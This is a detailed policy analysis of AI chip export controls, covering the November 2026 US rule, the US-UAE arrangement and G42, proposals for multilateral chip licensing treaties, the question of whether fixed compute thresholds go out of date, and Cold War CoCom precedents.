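The rules still sort countries into classes with different levels of access. The table shows how they treat an order for 1,000 H100s, assuming no other restriction applies.

| Buyer | Enforced just before November 19, 2026 | Enforced since |
|---|---|---|
| Polish company, for its own use in Poland | No license | No license |
| Kazakh company, for its own use in Kazakhstan | License | License |
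| Malaysian company, for its own use in Malaysia | No license | License |
| American cloud company, for a data center in Malaysia | No license | No license, but monthly reports |
| German cloud company, for a data center in Malaysia | No license | License |
| Chinese company's subsidiary in Germany | License | License |
| Polish data center that will rent all 1,000 to a Chinese company | No license | License, unless they run a commercial recommender system |

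The main change from the AI Diffusion Rule is that BIS now names the countries it distrusts and restricts only those. The January 2025 rule restricted every country except 18 favored ones. India, which the Carnegie Endowment expected to use up its allocation quickly, now has no limit, and the European Union is no longer split between favored and restricted members. The restricted countries include the D:5 group, some others in the Middle East and Central Asia that have been under controls since 2023, and the five new ones. The United Arab Emirates has its own terms, which have given approved companies license-free access since July 10, 2026 (Federal Register, 2026).

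Location also matters less than it did. Four of the seven orders in the table are for use in Poland or Germany or by an American company, but two of those four need a license because of who owns the buyer or who will rent the chips. Moving a data center across a border is therefore less likely to get around the controls, but sellers find it harder to comply because they have to know each customer's parent company and who will rent chips from that customer.

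### What Washington gains and loses by acting alone

The United States could make these changes quickly because it needed no other government's consent. BIS put the November rule on public display on a Monday, and it took effect that Thursday. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reported that BIS had again skipped the usual notice-and-comment period. Negotiators would have needed at least months to get Malaysia or Brazil to accept the same terms, and smugglers could have used that time to stockpile chips.

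The decision itself was much slower. BIS took eighteen months to produce its promised replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule, and Wiley calls the controls on remote access "long-awaited". No foreign government had a veto during that time, so the US government must have caused much of the delay.

Rules that one government can change in three days are also hard to plan around, because large data centers can take years to plan and build. A Malaysian company that began designing a data center in January 2025 would have faced three sets of rules in 22 months. At first it would have expected to compete for a share of a national allocation. By that summer it could have bought as many chips as it could afford, and by the end of 2026 it would have needed a license again.

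BIS has reversed itself even faster than that. At the end of September 2025 it extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates. Six weeks later it suspended the change for a year (Bureau of Industry and Security, *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls*, 2025). Exporters that had promptly paid to start checking the ownership of thousands of customers were worse off than those that had waited. If this happens often, companies learn to put off complying.

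Officials within a government that acts alone can also disagree. When BIS announced the November rule, it said the rule had been written by the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the president. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. Days earlier, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* had reported that the Commerce Department was completing the rule and could use it to answer its critics.

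The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not say why it disclaimed authorship. The departments may have disagreed about the contents, or they may have divided the work for ordinary reasons. Agencies rarely announce that someone else wrote their regulations, though, and the wording suggests that BIS did not want the credit or the blame. The rule lists BIS officials as contacts for questions, and they will have to explain to a data center in Johor what counts as "linked" and process its license application before February 17.

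## How do bilateral chip agreements work?

The most developed bilateral chip agreement is between the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The two governments announced it in May 2025, and in July 2026 BIS wrote special terms for the UAE into its regulations.

### The May 2025 framework

*U.S. AI Statecraft*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, traces the agreement's background to the 2024 deal between Microsoft and G42. According to CEPA's *Mideast AI Bonanza Risks Undercutting US Chip Controls*, American officials allowed that deal only on strict security conditions, including that G42 cut its ties with Chinese technology firms and engineers.

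On May 15, 2025, President Trump and the UAE's president, Mohamed bin Zayed, announced plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, starting with a 1-gigawatt data center. At very roughly 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and networking, 1 gigawatt would run about 500,000 advanced chips.

The agreement behind the campus is the "US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership". Its public text, the Commerce Department's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, has only four paragraphs, and the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' version (2025) has the same wording. The United States promises to "facilitate deeper technology cooperation", including the first data center, which must meet American security standards. The two governments also promise to make it easier for Emirati funds to invest in the United States and to set up a working group within 30 days. The text mentions "joint commitments"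 to protect technology but does not list them, and it includes no number of chips and no penalty for breaking a promise.

American press releases from the same visit give more detail. The Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) says the campus's computing power is reserved for "US hyperscalers" (the largest cloud companies) and other approved cloud providers. G42 would build the campus, American companies would operate the data centers, and the two governments would improve checks on customers. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025) adds that the UAE agreed to bring its national security regulations closer to American ones and promised to build or finance data centers in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE.

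The official statements did not specify which chips the campus would use, according to MEED's *US and UAE agree 5GW artificial intelligence campus*. PC Gamer's *The US has approved billions worth of Nvidia GPU exports*, citing Bloomberg, gives the best-known figure, a ceiling of 500,000 chips a year until 2027, up from 100,000 a year in earlier talks. G42 would get a fifth of the chips, and most of the rest would go to American companies' data centers in the region.

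Even if every chip were an H100, one year's supply would be ten times the UAE's three-year allocation under the AI Diffusion Rule. But that allocation didn't count validated American cloud companies' chips, so G42's share is a fairer comparison. At 100,000 chips a year, G42 would have received 300,000 in three years, close to the rule's limit of 320,000 H100s for a validated Emirati company. Nvidia's newer chips are more than twice as powerful as the H100, though, so 300,000 of them would exceed that limit.

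### Waiting for licenses

The framework did not authorize any exports. The UAE was then in Country Group D:4, which BIS uses for countries that raise missile technology concerns, so exporters needed a license to send AI chips there. In July 2025, two months after the announcement, *UAE and US working to 'get chips moving' after AI deal* (Combs, 2025) reported that the two governments were still trying to start deliveries.

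The United States granted the first licenses that autumn. According to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE*, they allowed Nvidia to ship tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips, all for data centers that American companies would run and none for G42. Digital Watch's *US greenlights Nvidia chip exports to UAE under new AI pact* presents the licenses as granted in exchange for Emirati investment in the United States.

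The Commerce Department did not approve sales to G42 until November 19, 2025, when it also approved sales to Humain, a Saudi AI company. Soliman (2026), in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, writes that the approval let "both companies" buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. This could mean 35,000 each or 35,000 between them, and Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) is no clearer. The GB300 is more powerful than the B200, so 35,000 of them come to at least 1.26 billion TPP, equivalent to about 80,000 H100s. Even if each company could buy 35,000, G42 got permission for only about a third of the chips it would have received in a year under its reported share.

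The approval for Humain came a day after the American and Saudi governments signed their own AI partnership. When the UAE received its regulatory upgrade the next summer, Saudi Arabia did not get one. In August 2026, Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) wrote in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* that they expected Saudi Arabia, Israel and other Gulf states to ask for the same upgrade.

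### The rule of July 10, 2026

In the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, BIS removed the UAE from D:4 and from D:3, the equivalent group for chemical and biological weapons, and added it to A:5, the group of close partners. BIS cited the UAE's investments in the United States, its improved export controls and its help in Operation Epic Fury, the American war against Iran.

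Exporters need no license to ship AI chips to most members of A:5, but BIS kept the requirement for one member, the UAE. According to the law firm Covington, BIS relied on the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide license requirement for the most powerful chips, though it was not enforcing that requirement elsewhere. Exporters could skip the license only if the recipient and every end user appeared on a new list, Supplement No. 8.

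| Recipient in the UAE | License needed for AI chips under the July rule? |
|---|---|
| The Ministry of Defense or another government agency | No |
| G42 or its cloud subsidiary Core42 | No, until April 6, 2027 |
| A subsidiary of Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle or xAI | No |
| MGX, a state-backed investment company | Yes, but BIS intends to review applications favorably |
| The Abu Dhabi National Oil Company, or any other unlisted state-owned company | Yes |
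| A German cloud company's data center | Yes |

Because every end user must be on the list, an exporter could not avoid a license by sending chips meant for the oil company to Core42. The oil company and the German cloud company could each ask to join the list. The Commerce Secretary must decide each request within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the National Security Adviser. BIS says it will consider an applicant's past record and ability to comply with the rules, but Latham & Watkins' *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE* (2026) notes that the rule does not specify what information to submit.

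BIS also now allows Emirati government agencies to receive certain military goods, satellites and industrial equipment without individual licenses, under a license exception called Strategic Trade Authorization. The listed American companies can use the exception too, for instance to import thermal cameras that guard a data center, but G42 and Core42 cannot. Freifeld (2026) observed in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* that the rule creates sales opportunities for American companies as the UAE becomes more important to US strategy toward Iran.

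The rule does not include the reported ceiling of 500,000 chips a year or any other limit on their number. Leber and colleagues conclude that companies such as G42 can now buy millions, and that G42 can do so without the security conditions that the Commerce Department attached to earlier shipments. In Combs's *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (2026), Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, called such commentary "inaccurate" and argued that the upgrade would improve security. Some Emirati companies had already built compliance systems to satisfy the earlier conditions, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). They may well keep these systems, but BIS can no longer punish a listed company for breaking license terms if the company does not need a license.

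Licenses had also limited Chinese customers' remote use of Emirati data centers. Leber and colleagues warned in August that these limits had disappeared for companies on the UAE list. BIS has since closed much of this gap with its November 2026 control on renting computing power to Chinese companies. The control is in part 744 of the export regulations, and under the July rule, being on the UAE list does not exempt a company from part 744. Core42 therefore cannot use newly bought chips to supply Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP without a license. Below that level, the November control does not replace the old limits.

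### What must G42 become by April 2027?

According to BIS's explanation of the rule, the two Emirati companies, G42 and Core42, must "become U.S. companies" by April 6, 2027, or apply again to stay on the list. The deadline is 270 days after the rule took effect.

Morgan Lewis points out that the rule does not define a US company. Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE* takes it to mean a company with its headquarters in the United States. Leber and colleagues cite reports that Emirati officials promised instead that American investors would own most of G42. A company that sold 51 percent of its shares to Americans but kept its head office in Abu Dhabi would meet the ownership test but fail the headquarters test.

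Under the binding text, the authorization expires on April 6, 2027, unless BIS gives notice otherwise. Unlike the explanation, the text does not mention US companies. Even if G42 moved its headquarters to the United States, it would still need that notice to keep the authorization past the deadline. If G42 changed nothing, BIS could still extend the authorization or approve a new application. The deadline therefore gives American officials some leverage over G42 without committing them to extend the authorization or let it expire.

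### What the two governments settled, and what BIS still decides

In the May 2025 framework, the United States agreed to support a large data center campus and the UAE agreed to protect the technology. The framework is much less substantial than a nuclear cooperation agreement, which sets out legal duties for both sides. If the United States stopped approving chips, the framework's four public paragraphs would give the UAE no remedy.

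Several layers of terms govern chip deliveries, and only some are public. Both governments published the framework, but the security conditions on the earlier licenses are mostly unknown because US law treats information from license applications as confidential. According to Just Security's 2025 article *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf*, the administration had not disclosed crucial terms of its Gulf deals and might not have decided them yet.

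The July rule is public and binds exporters and recipients, but BIS can amend it without Emirati consent. BIS also decides who joins the list, whether G42 stays on it, and what "favorably" means for MGX. The UAE has therefore negotiated better treatment under rules that the United States controls.

### A draft rule that would have made deals the norm

Early in 2026 the Commerce Department considered a worldwide version of this approach. Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) reported that the draft would have required American permission for virtually all exports of AI chips. The requirements for a buyer would have depended mainly on how many chips it wanted, and the draft did not sort countries into tiers.

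Officials planned a light review for orders below about 1,000 GB300s. A thousand GB300s have the computing power of at least 2,200 H100s, so this threshold was somewhat higher than the AI Diffusion Rule's small-order limit of about 1,700 H100s a year. Fudan University expected even buyers placing these small orders to face detailed checks of their owners, customers and funding.

Reports differ on the middle bands, including the size at which the buyer's government would have had to give assurances. According to Fudan's analysts, a company that wanted more than 1,000 chips would have needed approval before applying for a license. It would have had to disclose its business model and the customers renting its computing power, and American officials might have inspected the data center. The analysts object that this would have forced foreign companies to choose between losing their chips and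 exposing their customers' secrets.

The buyer's government would have joined the negotiation at about 200,000 GB300s. Fudan's analysts write that it would have had to give strict security commitments and that the recipient would also have had to invest in American AI. Freifeld, citing a document seen by Reuters, writes that the department was considering requiring either investment in US data centers or security guarantees. The difference matters to a country that can guard chips well but has little money to invest abroad.

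Allies would have faced these demands too. The British company Nscale, for example, planned to supply Microsoft with computing power from 200,000 GB300s. The AI Diffusion Rule had favored British buyers, but the 2026 draft could have drawn their government into talks over a single very large project. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official, thought the draft could help prevent diversion, but he called its license requirements "overly broad" and worried that the administration meant to use them as leverage over allies.

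The Commerce Department sent the draft to other agencies in late February under the title "AI Action Plan Implementation", and its contents became public on March 5. Nvidia's shares fell 1.7 percent and AMD's 2 percent. A White House official told the news site Axios that the draft did not reflect the president's position, and on March 13 the department withdrew it without giving a reason. An official quoted in Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) described the discussions as preliminary. A former official told Reuters that the withdrawal probably reflected disagreement within the administration, which seems likely given how quickly the White House disowned the text.

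On July 14, four days after the UAE rule took effect, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that the administration no longer intended to replace the AI Diffusion Rule and would focus on new rulemaking. The UAE's treatment therefore remained a special case. Morgan Lewis expects it to be the template if Washington considers similar terms for other Gulf states or strategic partners.

### The American AI Exports Program

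On March 16, three days after the withdrawal, another part of the Commerce Department invited American companies to join the American AI Exports Program, which President Trump had ordered in July 2025, well before the draft rule. The program and the draft rule both concern who gets American AI abroad, but the program promotes exports and does not license them. Companies that take part must still follow the export controls.

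The program invites proposals from groups of companies that can together sell a foreign customer everything it needs to run AI, from chips and data storage to models, cybersecurity and applications. Companies had 90 days from April 1 to submit proposals. A "pre-set" consortium must supply all of this and keep a package ready for sale at any time. An "on-demand" consortium forms for a particular deal and needs to supply only what that deal requires, so smaller companies have a better chance of joining. The Commerce Secretary selects the consortia in consultation with other departments, including State and Energy.

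A buyer government could benefit from dealing with one government-backed group instead of several vendors. But if exporting the chips to its country requires a license, the package still depends on getting one. BIS could in theory refuse to license a sale that its own department had promoted, although officials would probably try to settle such a conflict before announcing the deal.

### Are separate deals worth the trouble?

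The best argument for bilateral agreements is that officials can fit the terms to a particular risk. American officials worried mainly about G42's ties to China, so they demanded that it cut them. According to Fudan's account, the UAE also agreed to remove equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei. A general rule can set security standards, but the people writing it would struggle to foresee every such relationship in every country.

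An agreement can also make the host government answerable for missing chips. American officials have little power to search a warehouse in Dubai on their own, but Emirati customs officers can search it and the UAE can prosecute the owner. BIS stations an export control officer in the UAE and says it works closely with the authorities there. The public texts include no terms for what the UAE would owe the United States if smugglers moved 10,000 chips to China, so its accountability depends mostly on its wish to keep receiving chips.

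That wish gives Washington bargaining power. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* argues that only the United States can supply the Gulf with high-end chips at scale, and that it should ask for strategic concessions in return. Leber and colleagues doubt that it got many concessions for the July upgrade. They found no new Emirati security commitments and no visible concessions on relations with China or Russia, only the reported promise about G42's ownership. If they are right, the administration gave up much of its leverage before securing what it wanted, although the April deadline leaves it some.

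Secret terms invite suspicion and make it hard to judge whether a deal is fair. MGX invested $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance using a digital currency issued by World Liberty Financial, a company affiliated with President Trump's family. Senator Elizabeth Warren called the July rule "corrupt" and demanded that Commerce officials testify about it. According to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), nothing in the rule shows that these dealings influenced the decision. But BIS granted MGX favorable treatment in a single sentence of a 17-page document and gave no specific reason. Published criteria that applied to every country would have made the decision easier to defend.

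Unequal terms also encourage other governments to ask for exceptions, and officials have to negotiate and supervise each one. CEPA described the agency that enforces the security terms as understaffed and underfunded. G42 waited six months for its first approval under the framework, even though the UAE was an unusually attractive partner with plenty of money and energy, and a president's visit helped speed up the process. Dozens of poorer countries could not expect as much attention, and some would probably accept weaker safeguards or go without.

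Separate deals do not create a common standard. An approved company in the UAE may face different conditions from one in Saudi Arabia, so a cloud provider that works in both would have to satisfy two sets of requirements, and a smuggler could look for the weaker set. Officials could reduce these differences by using the same security terms in every agreement and negotiating only over matters that vary between countries.

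A deal that depends on good relations between two leaders may also end when one of them leaves office. Leber and colleagues think a future American administration could reverse the UAE's upgrade. Emirati investors are already diversifying. MGX recently put more money into a data center near Paris whose main customer is the French AI company Mistral. Leber and colleagues see this as a way to keep some options outside both the American and Chinese technology systems.

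## What would a multilateral licensing agreement contain?

In a multilateral agreement, several governments would apply the same rules to chip exports, so a cloud company with data centers in the UAE and Saudi Arabia would no longer face two sets of terms. No such agreement exists. The detailed proposals come from researchers, who disagree about what an agreement should do. Some want it to supply chips to any country that regulates AI well, while others want it to stop everyone from building more powerful AI.

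### The Secure Chips Agreement

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement. Its members would export large quantities of state-of-the-art AI chips only to states that an international agency had found compliant with a set of safeguards. The agreement is modeled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which similarly makes exports of nuclear material depend on international safeguards.

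The new International AI Agency would write the safeguards, monitor compliance and help spread the benefits of AI. The safeguards would develop from governments' domestic rules. Belfield expects these rules to require developers to assess the risks of a very large training run before starting it, protect their models from theft, report on their data centers, and let outsiders test models before release. An importing state would have to align its rules with the agency's safeguards and keep track of its advanced chips. If it failed to do so, members would stop supplying it until it complied.

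Governments would build the system in four phases. They would first give each chip a unique number and record its owners in a registry, which could begin with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. They would then add random audits and a chain of custody, a record of who is responsible for each chip at every step. In the third phase, they would require security features in the chips. They would not withhold chips from states outside the safeguards until the fourth. The first three phases would improve ordinary export controls even if nobody signed the agreement, so governments could start them without first deciding whether to carry out the fourth.

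The agreement would need few active members, because the critical suppliers are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Belfield argues that these governments would not want to supply a "compute haven", a country that attracts AI developers by regulating them lightly. Buyers would comply to keep receiving new chips, since old ones soon become uncompetitive. This is a good argument about commercial competition but a weaker one about danger, because a stock of H100s keeps its computing power and its owner can do more with it each year as algorithms improve.

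Read literally, the agreement would also cover the United States, which imports most of its AI chips from Taiwan. If the agency found American regulation inadequate, Taiwan would have to stop supplying American companies. National export controls put no such pressure on the largest American developers. The US government would probably resist this part of the agreement more than any other, and the agency might well find its regulation inadequate. Belfield counted a 2023 executive order among the foundations of US regulation, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

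Belfield thinks an agency made up of US allies is more likely than one that includes China, because the two powers are rivals and the US fears espionage. He acknowledges the objection that this would antagonize Beijing, but argues that China could at least regain access to chips by proving its compliance. China would still be in an awkward position, because it would have to admit inspectors from an agency run by its rivals, under safeguards it had not helped to write.

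Belfield leaves much of the agreement's text open, including how many chips make a "large quantity", how members would vote and how a state could leave.

### Other proposals

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) briefly describes a simpler arrangement, in which members share a list of countries subject to chip controls, "in effect requiring a license from an international authority". The list could name either the countries that may receive chips or those that may not. If members decide by consensus, any member can keep a new country off a list of approved countries. Under such a list, the Netherlands could have blocked the UAE's upgrade in July 2026. A list of banned countries would instead let any member keep chips flowing to a country that all the others distrust.

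Scher and Thiergart warn that such an agreement would be hard to protect against a member that later decided to break it. They add that the United States might not need international cooperation, at least in the short term, if strong export controls and very strong cybersecurity preserved its lead. It could then control frontier AI through domestic law, but other countries would have to trust American regulators to manage risks that could also affect them.

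*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more detailed scheme, which would let governments halt training runs above a chosen size, partly through export controls. An international council would decide which chips need a license, sort buyers into classes and update the rules. National agencies would issue or refuse licenses according to the chip, the buyer, the intended use and the number ordered.

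The strictest proposal is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). These researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit, fear that AI much smarter than humans would lead to human extinction. Their treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for those above 10^22. Members would have to keep every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents in a declared, monitored facility.

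Under this treaty, nobody could sell or move AI chips without permission from an international technical body. By default, the body would approve transfers between members and deny transfers to anyone else. The treaty would be stricter with chipmaking equipment, which even members could receive only if its governing council agreed unanimously. Chips usually last only a few years, but a country that joined the treaty, built chip factories and then left could make chips for many years.

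### The choices that negotiators would face

The table compares the three fuller proposals. "Open" means that the proposal does not settle the matter.

| Choice | Secure Chips Agreement | Global compute regime | Draft superintelligence treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| What needs permission | Large quantities of state-of-the-art chips | Chips on a shared list | All AI chips and chipmaking equipment; for non-members, other advanced chips too |
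| Who licenses | Exporting members, guided by the agency's findings | National agencies, under a council's rules | An international technical body |
| Voting rule | Open | Open | The United States and China must both agree |
| Who may receive chips | States that comply with the safeguards | Buyers in approved classes | Members |
| Allocation | Open | Limits for each buyer | No national shares, but a possible cap on world production |
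| Rented computing | Data centers report large jobs | Providers check customers above a threshold | Inspectors monitor the chips, whoever rents them |
| Penalties | No new chips until the state complies | Fines; loss of export rights and suppliers | Extra monitoring, surrender of chips, sanctions; force as a last resort |
| Withdrawal | Open | Open | 12 months' notice; the state must give up or disable its chips |
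| Poorer countries | Help with skills and computing infrastructure | Help with tracking chips | No dues, but no guaranteed supply |

Choosing the members may be as hard as choosing a voting rule. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that the G7, the OECD or the United Nations could convene their council. The Netherlands and South Korea are not G7 members in their own right. The OECD includes both but not China, which belongs to the United Nations. Taiwan, which makes most of the chips, belongs to none of the three. Scher and colleagues propose that Taiwan accept the treaty's rules and inspections without signing it, as it already does with nuclear safeguards through an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

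The proposed treaty would start with a two-member council, on which the United States and China would each have a veto. Other parties to the treaty could suggest amendments, but the council could adopt its own without their consent. For Brazil, this would be only a modest improvement on the AI Diffusion Rule, because two foreign governments would write the rules instead of one. However, the council could revise the treaty faster than a conference of 100 states could.

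No proposal includes a formula for dividing chips among countries. The global compute regime would set limits for each buyer, which would avoid giving Malta as many chips as India, but buyers could try to get around the limits through shell companies, as they might have done under the AI Diffusion Rule's small-order exception. The draft treaty would let its council cap world chip production to prevent stockpiling. If the council did so without dividing the output, the richest buyers would probably get most of it.

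The approaches also differ on rented computing. Al Ramiah and colleagues would make large cloud providers verify a customer's identity and project before granting access above a threshold. The draft treaty relies on monitoring the chips, so a customer from a non-member state could still rent them for permitted work. Its drafters say that members could ban such rentals if necessary. BIS's November 2026 rule instead applies mainly according to the customer's nationality and exempts only one kind of work, commercial recommender systems.

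The draft treaty's withdrawal terms are severe. A departing state would have to hand over or disable all its larger clusters during the 12 months' notice, even those it had bought legally, and other members could later use force if it tried to build superintelligence. The drafters accept that such terms may fail, since sanctions did not stop North Korea from developing nuclear weapons after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They mention a technical alternative, in which chips would need regular approval from several governments to keep working. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe a similar "offline licensing" system, which would let each chip perform a set number of operations before it needed a new license. Either system would make an export license subject to renewal, and buyers might well hesitate to build their economies on chips that foreign governments could switch off.

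Poorer countries would get some administrative help, but permission to import chips does little for a country that cannot afford them. Scher and colleagues put the 2025 cost of 16 H100s at about $500,000. At that price, 50,000 H100s would cost nearly $1.6 billion, not including the building and electricity. Belfield proposes an agency with a mandate to share AI's benefits but does not say who would pay.

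### An illustration: 50,000 chips for Brazil

Suppose a Brazilian cloud company orders 50,000 H100s from Nvidia for a data center near São Paulo. The order comes to about 790 million TPP, as much as the AI Diffusion Rule would have allocated to a country for three years. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and they travel in 6,250 servers of eight chips each. The United States, Taiwan and Brazil all take part in the agreement. This example fills some gaps that the proposals leave.

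If national authorities apply common rules, Nvidia asks one of them for a license. The agreement would have to specify which one, because the seller is American but the chips leave from Taiwan. Suppose the agreement names BIS. Its officials find the H100 on the shared control list, check the buyer's class, remaining quota and planned use, and approve the order. Taiwanese customs officers record the serial numbers, and Brazilian officers check them on arrival. The buyer reports to the Brazilian government on where the chips are and who rents them. After a year, Brazilian inspectors count the chips and send their findings to BIS.

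If BIS refuses, the company can try a supplier in another member country. Members would tell each other about refusals, as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an existing export control group, already do. But the other country's licensing authority could approve the sale unless the agreement obliged it to respect BIS's refusal.

Under an international licensing body like the one in the draft treaty, BIS cannot approve the order alone, and a refusal applies everywhere. The body must receive at least 14 days' notice before the chips move, but it has no deadline to answer. It presumes approval because Brazil is a member, but first checks that the data center is a declared facility. Its inspectors may watch the chips leave Taiwan and arrive in Brazil. The Brazilian government adds the chips to a register that it must update every 90 days.

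The company may then run existing models under monitoring, but it needs approval for almost any serious training. At full speed, its 50,000 H100s would pass 10^22 operations in less than four minutes and reach the banned level of 10^24 in under six hours. The agreement would therefore restrict use of the chips much more than ownership.

At the yearly inspection, an international team compares serial numbers with the register. If 500 chips are missing, checking 300 randomly chosen entries gives the team about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing chip. The treaty's council can then order a search of a suspected site, and Brazil must open it within 24 hours. But the United States and China must both agree to the search, so either could protect a friendly government by refusing. If national authorities investigated instead, neither country could block the others' investigations,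 but one member might suspend the company's licenses while another kept supplying it.

Both models depend on officials being able to find out what happens to chips after they are sold. Ansari points out that current export controls do not themselves provide this ability. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) examine ways to check where chips are, who uses them and for what. They suggest that governments could introduce these checks in about a year and that the checks could also support an international agreement.

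### Do fixed thresholds go out of date?

As algorithms improve, developers need fewer operations to train a model of a given ability. An agreement that bans training above a fixed number of operations therefore permits more capable models every year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed falls by a factor of three each year. Ho and colleagues (December 2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate a factor of about six. If a capability takes 10^26 operations today, developers could reach it with 10^24 in about four years at the slower rate, or in about two and a half at the faster one.

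Better algorithms could quickly erase the draft treaty's safety margin. The drafters set the ban at 10^24 operations because they expected models below that level to be safe with current algorithms, and wanted a buffer against better ones. The limit was slightly below the compute used to train models near the state of the art in August 2025, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 operations. By December 2026, a run of 10^24 operations would have matched one of between 4 × 10^24 and 11 × 10^24 at August 2025 efficiency. Models trained within the limit could therefore have surpassed DeepSeek-V3 before any government had begun to negotiate.

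The objection also applies to the Secure Chips Agreement. Belfield describes 10^26 operations as the emerging standard for extra scrutiny, but safeguards fixed at that threshold would not cover an equally capable model trained with fewer operations. Belfield concedes that the case for the agreement would be much weaker if algorithms improved significantly.

But developers need chips for experiments and for running finished models as well as for the final training run. A limit on how many chips a company may buy restricts all this work, even if no single training run crosses a threshold. The objection therefore weakens the case for limits on training more than the case for chip licensing, although licensing authorities would still have to reduce their exemptions for small orders over time.

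One reply is to update the thresholds regularly. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel review them, guided by tests of what models can do. If a new model matched an older one with a fifth of the operations, the panel could cut the threshold to a fifth of its previous level. The panel would need accurate training figures to do this, but Scher and colleagues note that confident estimates of training computation exist for only some well-known models, because public data are lacking. An agreement would therefore need to make developers report these figures, at least in confidence.

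Members would also have to agree to each reduction. Under the draft treaty, the head of the technical body could lower a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. Negotiators could reverse this default by writing in a yearly reduction that took effect unless members voted to stop it. A single veto would then block any vote to stop the reduction, so the limit would keep falling.

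Even a falling threshold eventually becomes impractical. The draft treaty's limit of 16 H100s for an unmonitored cluster would have to fall to about two chips after two years to offer the same protection at the slower rate of progress, and to less than half a chip at the faster one. Inspectors would soon have to monitor ordinary consumers' computers. A sudden advance could also outpace any schedule for lowering the limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, alone cut the operations needed about sevenfold.

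For this reason, they would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and work on more efficient AI chips. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and the ban would be harder to enforce than a chip license because researchers can email a new training method across a border. Governments that only want some oversight of the largest developers could probably manage with chip licensing and regular updates, but a ban meant to last for decades would also need the research limits.

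## What do the Cold War and supercomputer export controls show?

From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies controlled technology sales to the Soviet bloc through a committee in which any member could stop another's export. Members of its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, agree on lists of goods to control, but each member makes its own licensing decisions. The United States has also tried both negotiated and unilateral licensing for supercomputers. It had special controls on them for more than twenty years, first under an agreement with Japan and then through its own system of country tiers.

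### CoCom: a committee with a veto

The United States and its European allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, in 1949 to keep useful technology from the Soviet Union and its satellites. It met in Paris and eventually had 17 members: Australia, Japan and every NATO country except Iceland. The members agreed on a common list of goods without a binding treaty, and each government enforced the list through its own laws.

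A company that wanted to sell a listed machine to Hungary first applied to its own government. If that government favored the sale, it asked CoCom for an exception, which any other member could block. For less sensitive goods, governments could issue the license themselves and tell CoCom. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson 2006), a report for Congress, lists the power to block a member's export among CoCom's main features. Under the same rule today, Japan or the Netherlands could have stopped the United States from licensing H200s for Alibaba.

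The United States asked for more exceptions than any other member in the 1970s. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, the US government opposed nearly all exceptions for Soviet buyers until 1989. European governments complained that American farmers had meanwhile resumed selling grain to the Soviet Union.

The veto worked only on sales that members knew about. Between 1982 and 1984, the Japanese company Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union large milling machines that could shape ship propellers, and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned company, supplied the computers that controlled the machines. The sellers told their governments that the equipment was a simpler model that didn't need CoCom approval. The other members found out only after an employee of a Japanese trading company reported the sale in 1985. American officials said the machines helped Soviet shipyards build quieter submarines,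 although Soviet submarines had begun to get quieter before they arrived.

CoCom had no penalties of its own. Japan prosecuted Toshiba Machine, lengthened prison terms for illegal exports and hired more licensing staff. In 1988 the US Congress also banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading arm for three years, and barred their parent companies from federal contracts for the same period. The threat of losing American customers probably frightened exporters more than the Japanese court's small fine did.

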